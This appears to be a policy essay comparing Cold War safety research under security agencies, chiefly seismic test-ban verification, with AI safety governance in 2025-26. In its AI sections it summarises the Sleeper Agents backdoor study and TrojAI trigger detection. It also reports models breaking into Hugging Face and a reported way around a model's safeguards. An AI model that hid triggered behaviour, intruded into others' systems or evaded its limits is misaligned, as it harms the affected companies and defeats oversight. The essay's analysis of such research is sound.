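### Comparing two kinds of wave

The method that worked uses P waves together with surface waves, which spread along the ground. An analyst can apply it in four steps.

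1. Work out the location and depth of the event from the times at which P waves reached different stations. If it was more than 30 km deep, or more than 25 km out to sea, it was almost certainly an earthquake.
2. Measure the height of the P wave and divide it by the time that one cycle takes. The logarithm of the result, plus a correction for distance, is the body-wave magnitude. Suppose it is 5.0.
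3. Measure the surface waves, which have about 20 seconds between crests, and calculate their magnitude in a similar way.
4. Compare the two. An earthquake with a body-wave magnitude of 5.0 might have a surface-wave magnitude of about 4.0, while an explosion might have one of about 3.2.

In a study of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, the earthquakes' surface-wave magnitudes were on average 0.8 higher than those of explosions with the same body-wave magnitude. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times larger. An earthquake produces more of these long, slow waves because a fault slips for longer and over a larger area, while a bomb delivers one short push from a small space. The difference can be much greater. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb called Longshot under an Alaskan island. Its surface-wave magnitude was 3.9, but an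 earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would be expected to reach about 6.1.

The first step identified 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or above as earthquakes, and comparing the waves classified the rest. The method is weaker for small explosions, whose surface waves may be too faint to measure.

Seismologists worked this out from about 1963, too late for that year's Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. By the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had demanded in 1963, but there was still no complete ban, so poor seismology had been only one of the obstacles. The American military chiefs, for example, had supported the 1963 treaty on condition that a large programme of underground testing continue.

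### Records that anyone could buy

The Berkner panel had asked for modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations. ARPA paid the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, to build what became the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The first station opened in New Mexico in October 1961, and the network eventually had about 120, most of them abroad. The Soviet bloc, China and France did not take part. Each station had the same six seismographs and an accurate clock. Staff sent their photographic records to a central office, which copied them onto film and sold the copies for a nominal price.

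Before the network, a scientist studying an earthquake had to write to dozens of observatories and allow for differences between their instruments. Afterwards, scientists could get comparable records from around the world with a single order.

These records helped to establish plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. In 1965 the geologist Tuzo Wilson predicted which way rock should slip along the faults that cut across mid-ocean ridges if new sea floor was spreading from the ridges. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used the network's records to see where the ground first moved up or down, and found that the rock slipped as Wilson had predicted. This method worked well for large earthquakes, though it had failed as a test for small bombs. Studies of deeper earthquakes suggested that old plates sink under their own weight, according to a National Academies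 review. Magnetic surveys of the sea floor were at least as important as seismology in establishing the theory.

ARPA had good reasons to keep this work open. It needed many more seismologists, and students and professors could hardly build careers on results they could not publish. It also needed records from other countries, which might not have welcomed a secret American military station. Most importantly, a treaty would depend on evidence that both a suspicious rival and neutral governments could accept, and in the quarrels of 1959 and 1960 each side had readily dismissed data it could not check. Secrecy would have achieved little, because seismic waves cross borders and any country with a seismograph can record them.

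Civilian agencies probably would not have built the network. When ARPA stopped paying for it in 1967, Congress could not agree on who should take over, and routine maintenance and training stopped. The U.S. Geological Survey took over in 1973 and ran it on a smaller budget until 1996.

### What the Pentagon kept

The Air Force ran its own monitoring network, which grew out of a classified programme that Lizon dates to 1947 in *Silencing the Bomb*. The government also classified the formula it used to convert seismic magnitudes into explosive yields, so outsiders could observe the waves without knowing the official method of interpreting them. Some research that appeared open was released late. For example, researchers finished the Nevada comparison of explosions and earthquakes in 1971 but did not release it for several years.

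ARPA's seismic research budget also rose and fell with the agency's needs. It fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, a cut of about 86% after inflation, then rose to $18 million by 1982. Universities were partly sheltered because they received about $6 million a year throughout, though inflation nearly halved the value of that money during the 1970s.

Seismologists' research questions changed with the test-ban treaties. Around 1960, researchers were trying to tell whether an event was a bomb. After the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, they turned to estimating how big a bomb had been. Few people expected the Soviet Union to allow foreign instruments on its territory, so researchers concentrated on P waves, which they could measure from far away. They gave less attention to the stronger waves that travel through the crust and are clearest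 within about 2,000 km. Those waves became important again in the 1990s, when negotiators returned to a complete ban and could plan on stations inside each country.

This is the kind of steering that Forman and Oreskes described in physics and oceanography, though seismologists gained a lot from it. The neglected subject closest to safety was the harm earthquakes do to people and buildings, and Congress did not set up a national programme to reduce it until 1977.

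### Did Soviet tests break the 150-kiloton limit?

From 1976, when the United States and the Soviet Union began observing the threshold treaty, the Air Force estimated that some Soviet tests were well over the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government denied exceeding the limit. Scientists then had to work out how much of the estimated excess was real.

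The Air Force had based its formula on American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is cooler and lets more through. The same bomb therefore produces a bigger signal in Kazakhstan, and the formula overestimates its yield unless analysts subtract a correction.

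The official formula was secret, but seismologists published their own. For a yield of *Y* kilotons, the body-wave magnitude is about 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* in Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* in Kazakhstan. At 150 kilotons, the formulas give 5.68 and 6.08, so the correction should be about 0.40. The table shows what an analyst using the Nevada formula would conclude about a Soviet test.

| True yield (kilotons) | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with half the correction | Estimate with the full correction |
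|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 170 | 96 | 54 |
| 100 | 320 | 180 | 100 |
| 150 | 470 | 260 | 150 |

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary. But *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that they recommended only about half of what the data suggested. The reviewers wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. That caution is sensible for a warning system, but it made legal tests near the limit look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the U.S. government publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

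Critics of the treaty thought that even the half correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adjusted its calculations instead of challenging Moscow, and that Soviet tests soon appeared to be about twice the limit again. The suspicion was understandable, since the correction came just after the awkward results. But with only the half correction, a 150-kiloton test would still look nearly twice as large. The need for a correction was also clear before the treaty existed. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to Longshot, an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

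Other evidence also suggested that the Soviet Union was keeping to the 150-kiloton limit. Surface-wave measurements put its seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 at nearly the same size, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a country testing up to the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charges of cheating on a failure to allow for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

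Officials also misused the uncertainty in seismic estimates, which were usually said to be accurate to within a factor of two. In 1987 a Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a one in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more, so a cheat could not rely on a low estimate. Combining three independent kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the factor of two to about 1.5.

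The officials had a better argument about the correction itself. Random errors vary from test to test, but an excessive correction would lower the estimated size of every Soviet test, and a government that knew this could exploit it. The remedy was to measure a few explosions of known size at each site. The treaty provided for the exchange of such data once both countries had ratified it, but the United States did not do so until 1990, 16 years after signing.

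Van der Vink and Paine think this was deliberate. They argue that the departments judging whether a test ban could be verified also wanted to continue testing. Neither was neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned against testing and van der Vink for a university consortium that ran seismic stations. But their account fits what the government did. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a seismic station near Moscow, but the United States then withheld the equipment because of export controls imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan for twelve stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

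The Reagan administration preferred a method that used a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. Scientists calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The method cannot detect a secret test, because somebody has to bury the cable beforehand. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its explosions. American officials said the American explosion was below the limit, but according to the *Washington Post* the cable measurements gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons. Soviet seismologists, working from a distance, estimated 140.

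Sykes, who testified to Congress at least five times, recalls in Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that much of the resistance came from inside DARPA (formerly ARPA), the agency that had paid for the field's growth. He and other university scientists could still challenge the government because the seismic records were public. But the American government refused to publish the yields of several Soviet tests, even though the Soviet Union had provided them and agreed to their release. A Soviet journal printed the yields of many other tests in 1989.

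Private scientists got into the Soviet Union first. In 1986 Paine's group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary stations around the Kazakhstan test site, and a larger joint network followed in 1988. DARPA still controlled much of the money. The joint programme got $7 million in a year when congressional committees had suggested $7 million and $10.3 million. GAO's *Funding for the U.S./U.S.S.R. Joint Seismic Program* found that the law itself set no amount and that DARPA provided what it thought appropriate.

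The US government dropped the word "likely" from its charge in February 1990 and ratified the treaty that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the joint experiments of 1988. The end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much, because the seismological case had been strong for years.

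## Artificial intelligence: what has happened as safety work moved toward security agencies

Seismologists could contradict the Pentagon because anyone could buy the records. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers are in a weaker position, because a few companies own the most capable systems and decide what outsiders see. In 2023 Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute within a civilian department to test the newest systems, known as frontier models. By the end of 2026 neither institute had "safety" in its name, and in the United States the NSA was deciding which models needed closer inspection.

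AI can do harm through misuse, when a person uses a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or through misalignment, when the system does something its developers and users did not intend. Alignment research addresses misalignment. Security agencies know much more about people who mean harm than about software that causes harm no one intended. If Sears was right that fear of a rival crowds out fear of the technology, we should expect misuse and theft to get most of the attention.

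### Britain's change of name

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes his assurance that its work "won't change". But the institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of his department were handling those subjects. He also said that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well, and that the government could not ignore this.

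Critics considered the defence partnership the most important development. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* said the partnership showed the government turning towards military uses of frontier AI, although such systems have weaknesses that could endanger national security.

So far the record looks better than the critics feared. The institute stayed in a civilian department and kept publishing. According to the reference article *AI Security Institute*, the institute reported in December 2025 that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. A few months after the renaming, it also started one of the world's largest funds for alignment research. Britain changed how it talked about AI and took on some new partners, but it did not hand the work to a security agency. A slower influence of the kind Forman saw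 in physics is still possible. The interim director in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the code-breaking agency.

The institute's funding did not increase when it was renamed. DSIT (2025), the department's published research plan, allocates it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget.

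### The American centre stops publishing

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a retreat from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre kept testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

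The centre had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, took over temporarily.

In June 2026 White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Officials had become more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Five months later the centre was still not publishing reviews.

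This worry has some merit, because a report explaining how testers got a model to break into a network would help attackers do the same. But a report can give the result and leave out the method. In 1990 Drell's panel told the public what share of American warheads had modern safety systems without revealing how to detonate one. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for the centre to keep publishing alongside the NSA's work. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the agency's expertise but argued that open findings help every later researcher. He also pointed out that the centre had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The halt therefore also took away one way for the United States to warn people about its rival's products.

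By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, not just machines cleverer than people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally.

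Critics of that arrangement fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, wanted nonpartisan experts to make these decisions. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The AEC's safety staff were also close to power, but they got little from it. The Associated Press also compared the centre with the government's car-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. An informal line to the White House is worse than either a public agency or a properly classified one, because nobody outside can tell who approved what.

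### The NSA and unreleased models

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA the most important role and set up the following procedure.

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified set of tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".
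3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a licensing system. Christopher Koopman, who runs a research group called the Abundance Institute, replied that a company can refuse to hand over its model but "can't decline the label", which rests on tests the company cannot see or contest. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes him and reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

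On 4 August the administration showed a draft of the voluntary arrangement to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but said it would not publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. A Semafor columnist suggested instead that the government had not yet worked out a method worth keeping secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that members of Congress were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". In September Trump asked the leading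 companies to accept a voluntary safety pact and police themselves, but his administration has not said how it will check that they do.

In practice the reviews may be less voluntary than the order says. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it because he thinks no other federal agency has the skill to attack-test the best models. The government's request that companies pause some encryption research came out of the same private contacts. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October Trump put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies,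 including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly helped him get the job. The task force has concentrated on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026).

Secret reviews can still improve a product. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Another company had apparently reported a way around the models' limits on finding software flaws, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a legal research group. Officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before lifting the restrictions. But the Brennan Center complains that the order does not specify who has the final word when the testers and the company disagree. It also notes that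 developers know from Anthropic's treatment that defying the government is risky. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not drop contract terms against mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. A judge later found the label unconstitutional.

The NSA also has two interests in these models, as it did in ciphers. It judges whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, and it would like to use one that is. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The same report says the agency was trying out Mythos, both to test American military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One had reported in May that Jim Himes, a Democratic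 congressman, thought it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the best hacking tools. He may be right, but the agency's two interests could still conflict.

The tests cover only part of what could go wrong. A test of hacking ability shows what a model could do, with or without instructions, but not how likely it is to do it without being told. Both ability and likelihood mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found three similar cases of its own. A misuse test would have shown that the models were capable of this, but only alignment research could have predicted it. The NSA's programme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which nobody can recall after a later review.

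### Who pays for alignment research

The British-led Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders, including Canadian and Australian government bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and several charities, but no defence or intelligence agency. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Because the institute tests OpenAI's models, this funding raises a question of independence unrelated to national security.

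In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. The project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The table compares four programmes with public budgets. The figures for the last three come from Government Technology's article and the two American sponsors' announcements.

| Programme | Sponsor | Amount | Main concern |
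|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | British institute and 15 partners | over £27 million | Misalignment |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | British institute | £5 million | Misuse and failures of critical systems |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 awards | US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million | Unintended failures |
| Technical AI safety call, 2025 | Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder | about $40 million planned | Mostly misalignment |

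Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the Challenge Fund's limit as £200,000 per project. Despite the security in its name, the British institute backed alignment more heavily than misuse in its grants to outsiders. The table leaves out the institute's spending on its own staff, which the published budget does not divide between the two subjects.

American defence and intelligence agencies have funded research closely related to alignment, though they rarely use the word. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started TrojAI, a programme to detect hidden triggers that an enemy might plant in a model. For example, a model that reads road signs might work perfectly until somebody sticks a yellow note on a stop sign, and then report a speed limit. Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, a model that behaves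 well while people are checking it and badly later. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

The intelligence agencies' money could therefore help alignment, but finding a trigger planted by an enemy differs from finding a bad goal that arises by accident in training. Researchers can practise finding triggers on models with known ones, but nobody knows beforehand what an accidental bad goal looks like.

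DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, was closer still. It studied decisions on which experts disagree, such as which wounded soldier to treat first. Researchers tried to measure how closely an algorithm's choices matched those of a trusted human, and whether a closer match made people more willing to leave decisions to it. The work is useful, but it covers alignment with only one kind of person in one kind of emergency, which is what an army would want to know about first.

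The June 2026 order better reflects current American priorities. It directed officials to find out whether existing federal grants could go to people developing AI that detects software flaws, but made no similar provision for alignment.

Companies probably spend more on alignment than all of these programmes together, since they pay for the staff and the computing power, but their public figures seldom separate it from other research. The companies' promises are also hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that it had never received close to that share. A government fund that publishes its grants is small by comparison, but outsiders can see which research it paid for.

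### The case for a security approach

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for bringing in the security agencies in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to surpass people within a few years and thought companies were guarding their discoveries so badly that China could steal them. He predicted that the American government would take over the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. His argument was partly about safety, since a country with a lead of two years, rather than two months, could spend some months making sure its systems were aligned without losing its lead.

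Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader being willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Trump rejected a 90-day review because the United States was ahead and he wanted to stay there, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner hoped for. The encryption pause partly supports Aschenbrenner, since officials asked companies to give up some time. But they were worried about what an adversary might do with the results, not about misalignment. The White House's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes AI as a race the country intends to win.

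Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They treat AI as a security matter but oppose a secret national project to build superhuman AI. They argue that a rival would notice the data centres and might sabotage them instead of waiting to lose the race. They think this threat could restrain all the great powers, much as the fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear states. Meanwhile, they think governments should keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists.

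The plan might allow more time for alignment research, but it does not itself provide that research. It also assumes that a government could tell from outside when a rival had gone too far. Seismologists needed years of open research to agree on how to recognize an underground explosion, and an AI training run produces no seismic signal.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence research group in Washington, gives a narrower reason for the military to care about safety. Armed forces need systems that do what commanders intend. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes how American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen, although no enemy had tampered with the batteries. Scharre worries that an army in a hurry will skip the testing that would reveal such faults.

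This is a good argument because it gives a security agency a selfish motive for alignment, as the Navy had for keeping its reactors safe. But it applies only to failures the agency would regret. A weapon that reliably does what a general wants is aligned with the general, but it may not make other people safer.

### The case against it

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think that security talk makes AI less safe. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), starts from the numerical limits on risk that engineers developed for reactors and other dangerous systems during the Cold War. AI has no agreed limits of this kind. They argue that companies and AI safety groups have filled the gap with looser terms, and have used an arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify putting unproven systems into military use. They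 say the United States is lowering its own defences, judged by the standards that apply to other military equipment.

The history of the warhead laboratories partly supports Khlaaf and West. Walske's limit of one in a million per accident gave Sandia's engineers a definite design target, and Peurifoy a standard to cite when he complained that older weapons fell short. But Khlaaf and West make the Cold War limits sound more widely accepted than they were. Walske set his in a letter, without public involvement, and the armed services kept weapons that missed it for more than twenty years. Only a public fight made the AEC's reactor experts test their assumptions.

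It is also unclear whether anyone could set such a limit for misalignment today. Sandia could burn a circuit board and see whether it conducted electricity, but nobody has an equally good way to find out how often a model would act against its users in a situation its testers have not thought of. That is an argument for more alignment research before armies rely on these systems, so on this point Khlaaf and West share some ground with the people they criticise.

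### How AI differs from the older cases

In 1946 the American government owned nearly everything to do with atomic energy, and in the 1960s ARPA paid for most of seismology. In AI, private companies own the models, employ most of the leading experts and pay for the computers. No law makes information about AI secret from the moment somebody discovers it. A government can classify its own test results, but it needs a company's agreement, a contract or another legal power to control the company's research. Security agencies therefore have less control than the AEC had, and they may come to depend on the companies they inspect. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a time during the export dispute.

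Safety and capability are also harder to separate in AI. An emergency cooling system does not make a reactor more powerful, and a traceable weld does not make a submarine faster. But in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed a method for training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, largely because they wanted systems to do what people meant. The same method later helped turn raw language models into popular commercial products. An agency that wants useful AI has a reason to pay for some alignment research. It also has a reason to keep the results from rivals, even when the rivals would be safer with them, as happened with the locks on nuclear weapons.

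The largest difference from the older cases is that AI safety research was already partly secret before any security agency became involved. In those cases, one could compare secret military work with what universities might have done openly. For frontier models, the realistic alternative is a company that chooses what to publish. An NSA review adds at least one reader from outside the company, although that reader may tell the public nothing.

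Companies used to let the American testing centre examine their models before release, and it published reports on the models' abilities. Officials halted the reports in June 2026, but Gizmodo noted that the centre was expected to go on testing models for the government. Officials may therefore learn of faults that a company has not disclosed, without the public finding out.

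## What separates the cases where safety research gained from those where it lost

The table lists the nine historical cases. "Firm" means that opened files, sworn testimony or published budgets support most of the row. "Mixed" means they support part of it, and "weak" means that most of the evidence comes from the agency itself.

| Case | Money for safety research | Outside scrutiny | Priorities | Evidence |
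|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian reactors (US) | Fell by over a third after inflation, then recovered | Weak until the 1972 hearings | Pulled towards breeders | Firm |
| Hidden reactor accidents (Britain, USSR) | Mostly unknown | Partly closed in Britain, almost wholly in the USSR | Production came first | Mixed |
| Navy reactors | Probably generous, but no separate figure | Strict inside, little outside | Stayed on safety | Weak |
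| Warheads | Modest, then steady; refits came late | Closed until about 1990 | Engineers stayed on safety, the services wanted new weapons | Firm to 1990, weak since |
| Biodefense | Rose enormously, apparently with little for accident research | Mostly open | Shifted towards attacks | Firm |
| Cryptography | Little changed | NSA tried to close it and mostly failed | Split between protecting and breaking codes | Mixed |
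| Computer security | Rose, unevenly | Patchy | Narrowed to keeping secrets | Firm |
| Space | No clear effect | Open at NASA, mostly closed in the Air Force | Military needs shaped the Shuttle and the debris data | Mixed |
| Seismology | Rose from $0.7 million to about $20 million a year | Open, apart from official yields | Followed the treaties | Firm |

No case did well in all three columns, though seismology came closest. Funding clearly rose in biodefense, computer security and seismology, and the money drew researchers towards the sponsor's problem. The Navy's reactor engineers and Sandia's warhead engineers kept working on accidents, but hardly any outsiders could check their work. An explanation that fits one column may therefore not fit the others.

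### Sharing the danger

Perhaps an agency looks after safety when its own people would be hurt. The Navy's reactors are the best evidence for this, but the sinking of *Thresher* and the deaths at the Army's SL-1 reactor count against it, since those crews were also at risk.

The factories and reactors that made material for American nuclear weapons are another counterexample. Their workers faced the hazards every day. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reported in 1987 that critics accused the Energy Department of allowing shortcuts at these sites that were forbidden at commercial plants.

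The shared-danger explanation works better if it is about people with authority, such as Rickover, who had a lot to lose if foreign ports closed to his ships. But in that case, the Navy's interest in its own fleet protected the crews. Shared danger may still help explain priorities, but it doesn't explain outside scrutiny, since a crew that wants a safe reactor has no particular need for outsiders to inspect it.

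### Unwelcome findings

Safety research might instead lose when its findings threaten the agency's main mission. Peurifoy's warnings about older warheads fit this explanation well, because refits competed with new weapons for money and attention.

Seismology doesn't fit neatly into either group. ARPA kept paying for research that made a test ban easier to verify while the military chiefs wanted to go on testing, but the findings weren't fully used. The Air Force's reviewers, for example, adopted only half of the correction that the data suggested for Soviet tests. Similarly, older warheads went more than a decade without Sandia's safer electrical system. An agency can evidently fund research for years without acting on it, so a healthy budget is poor evidence that the research and the agency's mission don't conflict.

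Khlaaf and Myers West describe an explanation from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Hiroshima bomb and later helped found risk analysis. He thought military organisations judge a risk mainly by its effect on the regime they serve, while democratic governments also count the harm to each individual. That would explain why the Navy was so much stricter about its reactors than about the W88 warhead. A reactor accident in a foreign harbour could cripple the fleet, whereas plutonium scattered over a village would be terrible for the villagers but leave the deterrent intact.

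The weakness of the mission explanation is that the mission can easily be defined afterwards to suit the result. If the mission is fighting wars, the services should have resisted safety measures that reduced range or explosive power and accepted those that required little sacrifice. They did resist the safer explosives. But the new electrical system required fairly little sacrifice, and it was delayed too. The delay was partly due to embarrassment rather than the mission, because a refit would have implied that Sandia had been wrong for years.

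### Needing to be believed

ARPA's decision to sell its earthquake records to anyone suggests that an agency opens its research when it needs outsiders to believe the results.

Needing to convince outsiders can also give officials a reason to hide things. Macmillan wanted Congress to trust British nuclear competence, so he withheld Penney's report on the Windscale fire. The AEC needed the public to trust reactors, and it left its 1965 accident study unfinished.

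The difference seems to be whether the audience could check the claims for itself. Any country with a seismograph could check claims about nuclear tests, but Congress could not inspect the inside of the burnt reactor at Windscale. Ports that receive nuclear-powered ships are in between, since they can sample the water but cannot read the reactor's logs.

Seismology also allows a comparison over time. The government may have first opened its data because it needed to be believed, but the data stayed open because academic libraries had copies. By the 1980s, an administration unenthusiastic about a test ban was keeping some Soviet yields secret, and academics could still use the earlier records to argue back.

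### Regulators and critics with access

The fourth explanation is that safety research does well when someone outside the agency can see the facts. Such access improves scrutiny almost by definition, so the fair test is whether it also improves funding and priorities.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between commercial reactors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had authority over, and the weapons plants, which it did not. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the weapons plants ran without independent outside oversight for nearly half a century, and by the late 1980s members of Congress could see that serious safety problems had accumulated. The Department of Energy had set up an internal safety office in 1985, but GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) noted that no law required it, so the department could downgrade it at will. In 1988 Congress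 created the board to advise the energy secretary, but did not give it a regulator's powers. Ten years later GAO was still complaining, in a report quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, that the department mostly regulated itself "in the name of national security".

This comparison favours outside regulators, but regulation was not the only difference. The weapons plants were also old, handled different materials and worked to military production targets. Some of the harshest descriptions came from people promoting a bill.

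Outside access does not explain every case. No outside regulator licenses the Navy's reactors, which have the best record in the table. Cryptographers had the information they needed to find the flaw in Dual_EC and described it publicly in 2007, but the standard stayed in place until 2014. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could see the AEC's research programme and repeatedly asked for work on melted cores, but it had no control over the budget. Access works when it comes with some power to force a response, such as a court order, a licence or a vote in Congress. The Navy partly made up for the lack of outside power by giving SUBSAFE's auditors the right to stop a submarine from sailing.

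Independence did not protect research money for long. The NRC's research budget fell by about half between 1981 and 1986.

### After an accident

The last explanation is that accidents drive safety work whoever is in charge. The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months of losing *Thresher*. Three Mile Island led the NRC to shift its research towards small failures and melted cores. Chernobyl soon led the energy secretary, John Herrington, to ask for an outside review of American weapons reactors. One result was the National Academies' *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors*, written by a committee whose members had mostly learned reactor safety in the commercial industry.

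The Shuttle is the best counterexample. The loss of *Challenger* led to a presidential commission and a new safety office, but *Columbia* was lost seventeen years later. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying problem the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people who see a fault many times without disaster gradually stop regarding it as a fault. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her view that the culture behind the first accident persisted through the second. NASA also had good models to learn from. According to NASA (2003), one of its teams studied SUBSAFE closely from July to December 2002, and Navy staff visited the Kennedy Space Center in January 2003, the month foam struck *Columbia*'s wing.

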